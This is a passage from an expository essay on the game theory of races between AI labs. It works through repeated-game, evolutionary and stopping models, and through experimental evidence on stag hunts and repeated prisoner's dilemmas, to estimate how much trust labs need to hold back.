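Game theorists have proved much more general results of this kind, known as folk theorems. If players are patient enough, a repeated game has an equilibrium for almost any pattern of play that gives each player more than the lowest payoff its rivals can force on it, which is 1 in this example. Patient labs could therefore also sustain a pattern in which one lab races every tenth round and the other always holds back, for average payoffs of 3.2 and 2.7. Racing forever is still an equilibrium too, so the folk theorems show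 that restraint is possible but give a lab no reason to expect it.

### Why repetition doesn't remove the need for trust

A lab that adopts grim trigger risks meeting a rival that always races. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Vespa, Weidman and Wilson, 2021) treats the whole repeated game as a single choice between these two strategies. The next table gives a lab's average payoff per round, with later rounds discounted.

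| | Rival uses grim trigger | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab uses grim trigger** | R | (1 − δ)S + δP |
| **Lab always races** | (1 − δ)T + δP | P |

If δ is above the threshold for grim trigger, this is a stag hunt. The belief b is now the probability that the rival will use grim trigger, and the general formula for the required belief gives:

b* = (1 − δ)(P − S) / [(1 − δ)(P − S) + R − (1 − δ)T − δP]

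| δ | b* |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Races regardless |
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

At δ = 0.5, where textbook treatments say cooperation becomes possible, a lab must trust its rival completely. The trust required falls quickly as δ rises, because a lab that trusts the wrong rival loses only 1 point in a single round, while the gains from successful cooperation continue in later rounds.

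The payoff for holding back alone (S) doesn't appear in the condition for grim trigger, but it does affect b*. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) distinguishes the δ a player needs when it is certain the other will cooperate from the δ it needs when the other is equally likely to cooperate or always defect. In this example, they are 0.5 and 0.6. If S falls from 0 to −3, the δ needed under certainty stays at 0.5, but the other rises to 0.75. A lab that could lose its best customers by holding back alone for one quarter therefore needs a higher δ, more trust in its rivals, or both.

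The requirement also rises with the number of rivals. Vespa and colleagues extend the formula to groups in which one defector is enough to end cooperation. If five labs have a δ of 0.8, each must be at least 14% sure that all four rivals will use grim trigger. If the rivals choose independently, each lab must be at least 61% sure that any given rival will use it.

### When a lead could end the game

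If a lab gets far enough ahead, its rivals may no longer be able to punish it, which would end the repeated game. Suppose the labs are perfectly patient, so that δ is just the chance that the game continues. If they see a 20% chance that a decisive lead will end it after the current round, each needs to be 14% sure that its rival will cooperate. At 40%, each needs to be 50% sure, and above 50% no amount of trust is enough to support cooperation.

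Cooperation can fail long before the labs reach that point. If both know that δ is 0.9 now but will fall to 0.4 in round ten and stay there, they will race from round ten onwards. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so they race in round nine too and, by backward induction, in every earlier round.

Benoît and Krishna give an example with no last round, in which δ starts close to 1 and falls towards 0.5 without reaching it. With T = 5, R = 2 and P = 0, grim trigger needs a δ of at least 0.6, so joint racing is the only equilibrium, however patient the players are at first. With T = 4, it needs only 0.5, so they can cooperate. Cooperation depends on whether δ eventually falls below the threshold, not on whether the game ever ends.

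The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it implausible that people could calculate the exact stage at which cooperation stops being worthwhile and be sure that everyone else had too. Labs that don't know when δ will fall can still cooperate. Suppose δ is 0.9 and each round carries a 10% chance of a permanent drop to 0.4. The labs can then act as if δ were 0.81, and the required belief is only 13%. A forecast that convinced everybody that decisive AI was exactly two years away could therefore start a race between labs that had been cooperating while nobody knew the date.

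Small acts of restraint may last longer than large ones. Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, give the condition under which a class of games has nontrivial equilibria even as δ falls towards zero. Benoît and Krishna show that a continuous range of choices can help because players can agree on a change so small that cheating gains almost nothing and even a weak threat deters it. Two labs close to a decisive lead might keep a promise to test for an extra week but not a promise to pause for a year.

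Racing can also end the repeated game by giving one lab a permanent lead. Suppose δ is 0.8 and a lab that races alone for one round has some chance of gaining such a lead, after which it gets 5 in every round and its rival gets 0. If that chance is 20%, the required belief rises from 14% to 39%. If the chance is 30%, the required belief is 65%, and if it is above 37.5%, the lab races however much it trusts its rival. If Aschenbrenner is right that a secret crash programme could create such a lead, repeated play does little to deter racing.

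### RAND's repeated race

Abraham and colleagues extend their two-country model to a repeated game that ends when AGI arrives. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p. If it arrives, the countries get the one-shot game's payoffs for their choices in that round, including the shared disaster cost c if either was racing. If it doesn't, they get an interim return from ordinary AI progress and play again. This return is C for each country if both hold back and D for each if both race. If only one races, it gets F and the other gets E.

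If each country must choose one pace and keep it until AGI arrives, joint restraint is an equilibrium only if:

[(1 − p)/p](h − c) < C − F

Here h is the head-start gain, the expected value a country adds by racing alone. If the countries can use grim trigger instead, the condition becomes:

c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)h + p(F − D)

The left side is how much a country loses from a permanent race, and the right side is how much it gains by racing alone for one round before its rival responds.

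Suppose h is 2 and c is 1, which makes the one-shot game a prisoner's dilemma, and let C = 3, D = 1, E = 0 and F = 5. With fixed paces, joint restraint is never an equilibrium, because a lone racer gains both before AGI arrives and when it does. Grim trigger makes joint restraint an equilibrium if p is above 0.5, meaning the average wait for AGI is more than two rounds.

Abraham and colleagues don't calculate a required belief, but their payoffs imply one. A country must be 64% sure that its rival will use grim trigger if p is 0.6, 18% sure if p is 0.8, and 7% sure if p is 0.9. The calculation is simpler if the interim returns are the same whatever the countries do:

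b* = (1 − p)h/c

In the one-shot game, the required belief was h/c. Repetition multiplies it by 1 − p, the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, because the rival matches the racer's pace after one round and the head start helps only if AGI arrives before then. If h is 2 and c is 1, even complete trust is not enough in the one-shot game, but 40% is enough in the repeated game when p is 0.8.

A distant AGI helps cooperation through the interim returns only if C is greater than D, meaning that both sides do better in ordinary business when both hold back. Two companies might save a lot on computing and staff by slowing down together. But if faster progress brings in more revenue from new customers than it costs, D is greater than C, and a long wait for AGI makes racing more attractive. Abraham and colleagues also hold p constant, although they note that accumulated research might make AGI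 more likely with each round. If both sides can foresee p falling below the level that cooperation needs, backward induction applies again.

### A race between imitators

*To regulate or not*, by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), models an AI race without beliefs. Two teams compete for a large prize, which a safe team reaches after a fixed number of rounds. An unsafe team saves the cost of precautions and works s times as fast. The teams also share some income each round in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe team may be found out and earn nothing that round. A team that is always unsafe also risks a setback that wipes out all its gains.

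Each team follows one of three rules: always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy the rival's last move. In the main simulations, 100 teams meet in pairs. From time to time a team compares its average payoff with another team's, and the better the other team has done, the more likely the first is to copy its rule. Occasionally a team tries a rule at random.

Teams in this model don't form expectations about their rivals. The share of safe teams in the population replaces the belief b, because it determines how often a team meets a safe rival. One rule tends to displace another if it does better against an even mix of the two, which is the test for risk dominance. Safe play therefore tends to spread when a lab that did form expectations would need to be less than 50% sure that its rival would play safe.

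In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Two safe teams split the prize, but an unsafe team always beats a safe one and takes it all. The next table gives the results for teams that work 1.5 times as fast when unsafe, with the names of the games and the required beliefs derived from the model's payoffs.

| Risk of a setback | Game | b* | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
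| Below 33% | Deadlock | None | Unsafe play |
| 33% to 67% | Prisoner's dilemma | None | Unsafe play |
| 67% to 78% | Stag hunt | 100% to 50% | Unsafe play |
| Above 78% | Stag hunt | Below 50% | Safe play |

Between 33% and 78%, all the teams would be better off if they stayed safe, but they become unsafe, and Han and colleagues recommend regulation in that range. With five teams, the upper limit rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team that wins. The deadlock below 33% depends on the model averaging payoffs over rounds, which makes a prize worth more if it arrives sooner. If only the size of the prize counted, two unsafe teams would always do worse than two safe ones.

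Copying the rival's last move doesn't make short races any safer. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, contrast this with ordinary repeated dilemmas, where copying usually helps. A team that responds after one round is already behind, and its unsafe rival still takes the whole prize, so the threat to retaliate fails for the same reason it does against a rival with a decisive lead.

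In a long race, income matters more than the prize, and reciprocity works. Suppose the teams share an income of 4 per round, precautions cost 1 and nobody finds out about unsafe play. The copying rule then displaces unsafe play if the risk of a setback is above 25%, while unconditional safety does so only above 64%. If unsafe teams instead have a 50% chance of being found out each round, unconditional safety displaces unsafe play at any risk of a setback.

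Han and colleagues also conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races, because teams may be more careful than is good for them. But they measure social welfare by the teams' average payoff. A regulator that also counted harm to the public would have less reason to follow this advice.

The pattern of contacts between teams can change the results. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, modelled the same race on networks. Unsafe play became much less common when a few teams had many more connections than the rest, but hardly changed when every team had the same number.

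Forgiveness matters in evolutionary models too. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) studies repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which players sometimes make mistakes. Grim trigger never forgives a defection, so it can't be relied on to take over from a wide range of starting populations.

Imitation is a reasonable description of how safety practices spread among many companies selling ordinary AI products, but it fits a race to superintelligence badly. Only a few labs take part, and if the first race settles everything, there will be no later race in which to copy the winner's methods.

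### Would a lab carry out the threat?

A lab's threat to race deters a rival only if the lab would carry it out. Game theorists therefore look for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which each player's strategy is still a best response after any history of play. Grim trigger meets this condition in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because a lab whose rival races forever does better by racing too. But racing with dangerous technology may also hurt the lab that carries out the punishment.

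The long race in *To regulate or not* leaves out part of the risk of retaliating, because a team that turns unsafe in response to an unsafe rival faces no chance of a setback. If it faced the same chance as its rival, the copying rule would displace unsafe play only when that chance was above 50%, rather than 25%. The threat to retaliate would still be credible wherever the teams needed it, because a team facing an unsafe rival does better to turn unsafe when the chance of a setback is below 70%, and no team gains by being the only unsafe one when it is above 58%.

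The threat is also credible in the RAND model, where joining a race adds no danger and recovers the lost head start. It may not be credible if two racers create more risk than one.

Suppose one racer creates an expected loss of 1 for each side and two create a loss of 4 for each. With h still at 2 and joint restraint worth 6, a lone racer gets 7. Its rival gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by racing too, so a racer that knows this isn't deterred by the rival's threat to race. The game is now chicken, and more confidence that the rival will hold back makes racing more attractive.

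For this to happen, the first racer must add less danger than the head start is worth, and the second must add more. That is plausible if the main danger comes from how close the race is, as Aschenbrenner thinks, but less so if any single reckless project could cause the whole disaster.

Labs in this position could still threaten each other by agreeing that after a breach, the injured lab will race and the cheater must hold back. Neither would then gain by changing its own choice, and if they repeated the game with these payoffs, a δ of 0.25 would be enough to deter cheating. But they would have to agree on who had cheated, and the cheater would have to believe that the injured lab wouldn't back down first. A lab could believe this about its rival's resolve without trusting the rival at all.

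A lab can also punish a rival by slowing it down instead of racing it. In their follow-up, Han and colleagues suggest reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media, or refusing to collaborate. In their model of a short race, a safe team that does this also slows down. If a sanction cuts the unsafe team's speed from 1.5 to 0.75 and slows the safe team by the same 0.75, safe play displaces unsafe play when the risk of a setback is above 67%, compared with 78% without the sanction. If the sanction stops both teams, a risk above 33% is enough. The lab doesn't have to make its own work more dangerous to punish a rival this way, but a complaint to a regulator deters the rival only if the regulator can act before the race is over.

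## How doubt about a rival and slow detection change the trust needed

A lab's threat to race if its rival does will deter the rival only if the lab would notice the rival racing and the rival cares about the consequences. Either condition may fail. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which each lab doubts that its rival will ever stop and learns late if it does.

Two labs develop the same technology, each at full speed until it decides to stop. Stopping is permanent, because a lab that has broken up its teams and infrastructure may find them too costly to rebuild. A lab that has stopped keeps earning from the technology it already has, but its rival's progress reduces those earnings. Until both labs have stopped, a disaster may end both their profits for good.

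The model's main version uses five rates:

- α: how fast a lab's own development raises its profit
- β: how fast its rival's development lowers that profit
- λ: the disaster rate while anyone is still developing
- r: the rate at which labs discount future profit
- ω: the rate at which a lab learns that its rival has stopped, so the average delay is 1/ω

The main example sets α at 0.5, β at 0.25, λ at 1 and r at 0.1. If time is measured in years, a one-year race has a 63% chance of ending in disaster.

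### Where the race ends if labs see everything

A lab whose rival has already stopped can raise its profit at rate α by continuing, but it risks losing everything at rate λ. It continues until λ reaches α.

Suppose α is 0.5, and λ starts at 0.2 and doubles about every 1.7 years. After 2.3 years, λ reaches 0.5. From then on, a lab that sees its rival stop will stop too. If both labs know this and see each other's decisions at once, either can end the danger for both by stopping. Neither has a reason to go on, so they stop after 2.3 years in every equilibrium. Each lab has to be certain that its rival is rational, but it doesn't need to believe the rival has good intentions, because stopping is now better for the rival than going on.

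Competition can still make labs continue longer than one lab would alone. In another example, two labs compete for shares of a market that grows as their technology improves. With one set of parameter values, a lab whose rival never got started would stop after 1.9 years, while two competing labs might continue for up to 3.5 years.

Labs in this model also accept high risk before they stop. At α = 0.5, a lab keeps going until the chance of a disaster within a year is about 39%, because a disaster costs it only its future profits.

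### What slow detection costs the lab that stops first

To study doubt, Fudenberg and Koh hold λ constant at a level above α, so each lab would want to stop immediately if the other did. For the main example with ω at 0.5, an average delay of two years, the next table shows the value of a lab's future profits under this assumption as a multiple of its current yearly profit.

| What happens | Formula | Value |
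|---|---|---|
| Both labs stop now | 1/r | 10 |
| The rival has stopped, and the lab races until it finds out | (r + ω) / [r(ω + r + λ − α)] | 5.45 |
| The lab stops first, and the rival stops when it finds out | (r + ω) / [r(ω + r + λ + β)] | 3.24 |
| Both labs race for ever | 1 / (r + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| The lab stops, and the rival never does | 1 / (r + λ + β) | 0.74 |

If a lab is certain that its rival will follow, stopping first is worth 3.24 and racing for ever only 1.18. Slower detection makes stopping first less attractive, because the lab's profits shrink and the danger continues until the rival finds out. Stopping first is no longer worthwhile if:

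ω < rα / (λ − α + β)

In the example, this limit is 1/15, which corresponds to an average delay of 15 years. With a longer delay, two labs can race forever even if each is certain that the other is rational, although stopping together is also an equilibrium.

With a shorter delay, both labs eventually stop in every equilibrium, but not necessarily immediately. A lab gets 5.45 if its rival has already stopped and 3.24 if it stops first, so each prefers the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is fast, this waiting prolongs the race by a time of the same order as the average delay.

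### The trust needed to stop together or to stop first

Suppose a lab thinks its rival is rational with probability p and otherwise will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh call the rival that never stops a "crazy" type, but it needn't be irrational. A lab would also never stop if it didn't believe in the danger, or if its profits grew faster than the disaster rate, for instance with α at 1.1 and λ at 1. So p also covers doubts about what the rival wants and what it believes about the risk.

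If the labs have agreed to stop on the same day, each can keep the agreement or race on until it has confirmation that the other has stopped. Against a rational rival, keeping the agreement is worth 10 and waiting for confirmation 5.45. Against a rival that never stops, keeping it is worth 0.74, and waiting means racing for ever, which is worth 1.18. These are the payoffs of a stag hunt, with R = 10, T = 5.45, P = 1.18 and S = 0.74. The usual formula gives the required belief:

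p = (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)] = 0.44 / (4.55 + 0.44) ≈ 9%

Without an agreed date, one lab has to stop first and hope that its rival follows. Call the value of doing so F, which is 3.24 in the example. The lab gets F if its rival is rational and S if it isn't, while racing for ever is worth P. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile if:

p ≥ (P − S) / (F − S) = 0.44 / 2.50 ≈ 17%

Fudenberg and Koh give both thresholds as odds, p/(1 − p), so the percentages here are calculated from their formulas. The two thresholds divide trust into three zones.

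| Belief that the rival is rational | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both labs race for ever in every equilibrium |
| 9% to 17% | Stopping at once and racing for ever are both equilibria |
| Above 17% | Stopping at once is an equilibrium, and certain endless racing is not |

In the highest zone, two rational labs may still race forever if each keeps waiting for the other, but the chance of this shrinks quickly as trust grows, from at most 24% when p is 30% to at most 4% when p is 50%.

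Low trust thresholds don't make the labs safe, however. If each lab has an independent 50% chance of being rational, there is a 75% chance that at least one never stops, which makes disaster certain. At 17% trust, a lab can be right to stop because racing would be even worse, and still expect a disaster.

The thresholds are low mainly because the example is so dangerous. The next table changes only the disaster rate.

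| λ | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 7% |
| 1 | 9% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 24% |
| 0.6 | 45% | 38% |

At λ = 0.6, the middle zone disappears. Waiting for confirmation is fairly safe, so stopping together requires more trust than stopping first. Below 38% trust, the labs race forever in every equilibrium. Between 38% and 45%, an agreement to stop on the same day would fail, but one lab could stop first and the other could follow.

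The discount rate, r, also affects the trust needed. The paper, including its version of 17 August 2026, states that r must exceed α − β, but its main example breaks this condition, with r at 0.1 and α − β at 0.25. The error appears harmless, because the values above are finite as long as r + λ exceeds α − β, and λ is already greater than α. But a rate that meets the condition gives quite different thresholds. With r at 0.3 and λ back at 1, stopping together requires 19% trust and stopping first requires 47%, because a less patient lab puts a lower value on the profits that a disaster would destroy.

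### When faster detection makes restraint harder

Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because the rival follows sooner. But it also makes waiting for confirmation more attractive, which weakens an agreement to stop together. The next table uses the main example again.

| Average delay (years) | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 30% |
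| 2 | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 12% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 6% |

As the delay approaches zero, a lab that waits for confirmation loses almost nothing. In stag-hunt terms, T approaches R, so stopping together requires nearly complete trust. The trust needed to stop first falls towards 5% but never below it.

Fudenberg and Koh show how this affects labs with odds of 0.09, or about 8% trust. The labs can stop together if the average detection delay is longer than about 2.3 years. Below that, each would rather wait for confirmation, so the agreement fails. Neither will stop first until the delay falls below about seven months, so with delays between seven months and 2.3 years they race for ever.

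This reversal affects only a narrow range of beliefs, from about 7% to 12% in the main example. With λ at 0.6, the range is about 34% to 42%. Labs with trust above these ranges can always find some way to stop.

The trust needed also depends on what the labs detect. In *Racing to Ruin*, the signal confirms that a rival has stopped, and a lab can safely wait for it before stopping because a rival that has stopped can never restart. If the rival could restart, a lab that kept developing past the agreed date would risk losing the rival's cooperation.

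### Labs that can slow down and resume

In the pacing model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let labs slow down and resume. Labs face no danger while they stay at or below the safety threshold, which rises at a fixed speed g. Above the threshold, the disaster rate stays the same or rises as they move further above it.

Their results depend on the effective hazard, the constant disaster rate that would make a race starting from the safety threshold worth as much as the actual race. For two equal labs on the threshold, the values of the two outcomes, again as multiples of current profit, are:

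Joint pacing: 1 / [r − g(α − β)]

Joint racing: 1 / (r − α + β + effective hazard)

Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing if the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth that both labs give up by pacing. Below this cutoff, the labs are in a deadlock, and no amount of trust will make them pace.

Above the lower cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium. Racing is also an equilibrium until the effective hazard passes a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α. Beyond that, a leading lab on the threshold does better to pace for a while even if its rival always races, because the pause from danger is worth more than the lost growth. Always racing is then no longer an equilibrium. But labs that are level still have reason to worry about each other, since a lab that slows down alone loses profit while its rival keeps creating the danger.

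In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which is between the cutoffs, so the labs are in the mixed region. Each lab gets 0.4 if both pace and only 0.345 if both race, but both outcomes are equilibria.

The unit of time in this example must be longer than a year to be realistic. If labs discount profits at 10% a year, one unit lasts 30 years, and a lab's own development raises its profit by only about 7% a year. The example illustrates the three regions but doesn't show which one real labs are in.

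Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive because labs give up less growth when they keep to the speed of that research. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5. With a constant disaster rate of 0.9 above the threshold, the labs would move from the mixed region to the one where only pacing survives. Governments could therefore make cooperation easier by paying for safety research, although g is fixed in the model, so we can't use it to estimate how much such spending would speed up the research.

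Cooperation is harder to achieve between unequal labs. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, so the leader has to give up its lead. In the same example, a leader that is 0.1 ahead gets 0.345 by racing. If it paces while the follower catches up, it gets 0.340 if the follower then keeps racing, and the formulas give it 0.370 if the follower then paces. For pacing to be worthwhile, the leader must therefore be at least 17% sure that the follower will pace once the labs are level.

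With a constant disaster rate of 0.9, a lead of 0.2 raises the trust required to 48%. If the lead is above 0.29, the leader races however much it trusts the follower. At that threshold, the leader earns about 2.4 times as much as the follower. Perfect monitoring doesn't help much here, because the leader has to give up its lead before it learns whether the follower will cooperate.

### How long a lab can hide a model

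Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag, L. They assume that a new AI model earns no profit, creates no danger and stays hidden from the rival until this lag has passed. A lab that secretly races can therefore build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. Pacing can hold only up to a maximum lag, L*, at which secret racing is worth exactly as much as pacing.

They prove this for a disaster rate that never rises above (1 − g)α. The simplest case is a constant rate of 0.9 above the safety threshold, with the other values unchanged. Secret racing is then worth approximately:

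0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L)

This reaches 0.4, the value of pacing, when L is about 0.61. With a longer lag, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Both labs still prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but each gains by cheating even if it is certain that its rival is pacing.

With shorter lags, the labs are still in a stag hunt, but the trust they need depends on the lag. Suppose the rival either paces until it sees a breach and then races forever, as in grim trigger, or races from the start. Joint pacing (R) is worth 0.4 and joint racing (P) 0.345. The paper doesn't calculate the required belief, but its payoffs imply the following values.

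| Lag | Secret racing (T) | Pacing against a racer (S) | Required belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.353 | 0.329 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.360 | 0.316 | 42% |
| 0.3 | 0.382 | 0.284 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.269 | 94% |
| Above 0.61 | Above 0.4 | Below 0.265 | None is enough |

As the lag in detecting cheating approaches zero, so does the confidence a lab needs that its rival will cooperate. With almost no lag, a lab can start pacing, see at once whether its rival does the same, and resume racing having lost almost no ground if the rival doesn't. A longer lag makes cheating more profitable and leaves an honest lab further behind when it discovers the cheating.

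The longest detection lag at which pacing can be an equilibrium, L*, depends on the disaster rate. At a constant rate of 0.7, L* is only 0.20. At a rate of 1 or above, pacing can be an equilibrium at any lag, but so can joint racing.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could shorten the detection lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), track their unreleased models. In their model, faster detection always makes pacing easier to sustain. Faster detection can be harmful in *Racing to Ruin*, where labs can't resume development and may face a rival that never stops. Since real labs could resume development after slowing down, this harm seems a greater concern for a permanent halt than for pacing.

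### When transparency tells a rival that it is behind

Monitoring can also reveal how much progress a lab has made. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies a lab that finds evidence of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish a warning. The warning lets others defend themselves, for example by fixing vulnerable software. But advanced labs find such evidence more often, so a warning also suggests to a rival that the lab is ahead.

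Suppose 60% of labs with such evidence have reached an important milestone, and a rival speeds up only if it is at least 50% sure that the lab has done so. If every lab published its evidence, the rival would speed up after every warning. But a lab that has reached the milestone has more to lose if the rival speeds up, so it stays silent more often. A warning is then a weaker sign that the lab has reached the milestone, and the rival speeds up after only some warnings.

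If pursuit by a rival lowers an advanced lab's payoff by 2 and a less advanced lab's by 1, and a warning has a gross benefit of 1 to the lab that publishes it, Ding's formulas imply that the rival speeds up after 25% of warnings. If a subsidy doubles that gross benefit, labs publish twice as many warnings, but the rival speeds up after 50% of them. In both cases, the rival believes there is a 50% chance that a lab that warns is advanced. A regulator who checked only the number and accuracy of the warnings would miss that the rival speeds up more often.

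Ding shows that warnings still reduce the total danger if the lab's only reason to publish is to prevent an accident that would also harm it. Such a lab warns only when the defences help it more than a faster rival harms it. A subsidy removes that guarantee, because the lab may then warn for the money. A confidential channel can sharply reduce the chance that any given public warning makes a rival speed up.

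This gives labs that want to pace a reason to let an evaluator confirm that each lab is keeping to the agreed speed without publishing what that lab's best model can do. The evaluator would still have to report a breach quickly.

### More labs and dangers that last

Both models by Fudenberg and Koh have two labs. Their argument for a definite stopping point extends to any number of labs if observation is perfect and all the labs are rational, because each lab that stops knows that the others will see it and respond. Doubt is harder to overcome in a larger group. Suppose one lab has four rivals, all of them must stop, and the payoffs from the main example of *Racing to Ruin* stay the same. If the rivals' types are independent, the trust needed in each rival rises from 9% to 54% for stopping together, and from 17% to 65% for stopping first.

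Assuming that stopping is permanent probably overstates the trust labs need. A lab that could restart would lose less if its rival raced on, which raises S. Its rival would also gain less by ignoring an agreed stopping date, which lowers T. But labs that can restart have to keep choosing not to, which a permanent stop would not require.

Both models also assume that the danger depends only on the most advanced technology. If each active lab adds to the danger instead, a lab that stops makes it safer for its rival to continue. Fudenberg and Koh suspect that this could encourage the rival to race for longer. In the RAND model, holding back alone has a benefit when two racing sides create more danger than one, and a longer race by the rival would offset some of that benefit.

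The most important assumption in *Racing to Ruin* may be that the danger ends when development does. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that persists. If labs have to live permanently with whatever disaster rate they have reached, stopping only prevents it from rising further. A lab whose rival has stopped at the same level then stops too if:

α ≤ λ′ / (r + λ)

Here λ′ is how fast the disaster rate is rising. Suppose α is 0.5, r is 0.1 and the disaster rate rises by 0.1 a year. When the rate is 0.05, the right side is 0.67, so the lab stops. When the rate is 0.3, the right side is 0.25, so the lab continues.

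Greater danger now prolongs the race, which reverses the earlier result. A lab that already faces a high risk of disaster expects little future profit, so it loses little by adding to the risk. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

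## How people behave when they play these games

A player who already has a belief about the rival can compare it with the required belief, b*, to decide what to do. But b* doesn't measure how much trust people have in practice, or whether they act on it. Economists have studied both by paying volunteers, usually a few dollars, to play these games. The volunteers see all the payoffs, choose at the same time as an anonymous partner, learn the result and play again.

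### Stag hunts between strangers

Dal Bó and colleagues pooled eight stag-hunt experiments with 970 participants, who could not talk to each other before choosing. Hunting the stag corresponds to holding back. The next table sorts the experiments' 14 games by required belief and gives the share of participants who hunted the stag in the eighth round.

| b* | Number of games | Share hunting the stag |
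|---|---|---|
| 33% | 2 | 96% to 100% |
| 50% | 1 | 90% |
| 67% to 69% | 2 | 53% to 90% |
| 75% | 3 | 0% to 56% |
| 80% | 5 | 13% to 71% |
| 88% | 1 | 0% |

Cooperation falls as b* rises, but the five games with a b* of 80% gave very different results, so b* leaves a lot unexplained.

Three of those five games come from *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck, 2001), which kept b* at 80% and varied how much participants lost by choosing wrongly. A participant who hunted the stag alone lost 0.36, 0.8 or 8 times as much as each partner gained when both hunted the stag instead of the hare. By the eighth round, 55% of participants hunted the stag in the middle game, but only 31% did in the game with the largest loss. In the game with the smallest loss, the figure was 71%, which includes a later experiment with equivalent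 payoffs.

A participant who is 70% sure that the partner will hunt the stag should hunt the hare in all three games. The loss from hunting the stag instead ranges from about 5% of the gain from cooperation in one game to all of it in another. People may take more care when a mistake would lose them more. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* disputes this explanation. It held constant how widely the stag's payoffs varied compared with the hare's, and found that the size of the loss from a wrong choice then had no effect.

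Dal Bó and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which students played 16 stag hunts at once for 15 rounds. By the last round, 97% hunted the stag in the game with a b* of 24%, compared with 57% at a b* of 44%, 19% at 53% and 9% at 91%. The exception was a game with a b* of 80%, where half the students still hunted the stag. In that game, a wrong choice lowered a student's payoff only slightly.

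Other students played only one of the 16 games, with a b* of 62%. The share hunting the stag rose to a high level among these students but fell to 20% among those who played all 16. Dal Bó and colleagues suspected that playing 16 games was more confusing, but complicating a single game by offering five choices instead of two didn't reduce cooperation. They also looked at whether behaviour in one game depended on the games shown next to it.

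Groups playing the same game could end up behaving differently. With b* at 44%, more than 90% of one group of students came to hunt the stag, but fewer than 20% of another did. So a lab's early experience with its rivals may matter as much as the payoffs. Attitudes to risk made little difference. Dal Bó and colleagues paid some students in lottery tickets, which should remove the effect of risk aversion, and these students behaved much like the others.

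### Larger groups

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports experiments on a stag hunt with many players and several levels of effort. Each person's payoff rises with the lowest effort anyone in the group chooses and falls with that person's own effort. Everyone does best if all choose the highest level, but any level is an equilibrium if the whole group chooses it. Groups of 14 to 16 people soon fell to the lowest level, while most pairs who kept the same partner reached the highest.

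This fits the earlier calculations about several rivals. Suppose extra effort costs half of what it returns when everyone matches it. A player must then be at least 50% sure that nobody will choose less for the extra effort to be worthwhile. That requires 50% trust in the other player in a pair, but about 95% trust in each of the other 14 players in a group of 15, if they choose independently. Crawford's *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (1991) also attributes the pattern to players' uncertainty about one another's choices.

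The number of leading AI labs falls between these two group sizes. The experiment is most relevant to restraint that fails if any one lab breaks it.

### What talking changes

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, let participants send non-binding messages. Their stag hunt had a b* of 80%, and without messages participants overwhelmingly chose the hare. Pairs always reached the better equilibrium when both partners could send a message, but not always when only one could.

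This supports Farrell and Rabin's view that talk helps in a stag hunt, despite Aumann's argument that a promise to cooperate carries no information. Two-way talk may work better because a player who only receives a promise can't reassure the sender, who may then lose confidence and hunt the hare. Later experiments found that one-way messages can also work well, at least if the sender writes the message before choosing what to hunt.

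Cooper and colleagues also tested games with an additional cooperative strategy. In those games, one-way messages increased play of the best equilibrium, but two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures.

### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, covering 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. After each round of a repeated game, a random draw decides whether the same two players continue, and δ is the chance that they do. Participants play several of these games in a session.

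People have to learn from experience that cooperation is worthwhile when the future is long but not when it is short. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in people's first repeated game, and from 20% to 81% in their fifteenth.

By the seventh game, 14% of participants cooperated in the first round when the payoffs and δ ruled out cooperation as an equilibrium, and 49% did when they allowed it. When b* was also below one half, 56% cooperated. The next table shows some of the games behind these averages, with payoffs rescaled so that R is 1 and P is 0. The required beliefs are for a choice between grim trigger and always defecting.

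| δ | T | S | b* | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.875 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 5% | 86% |
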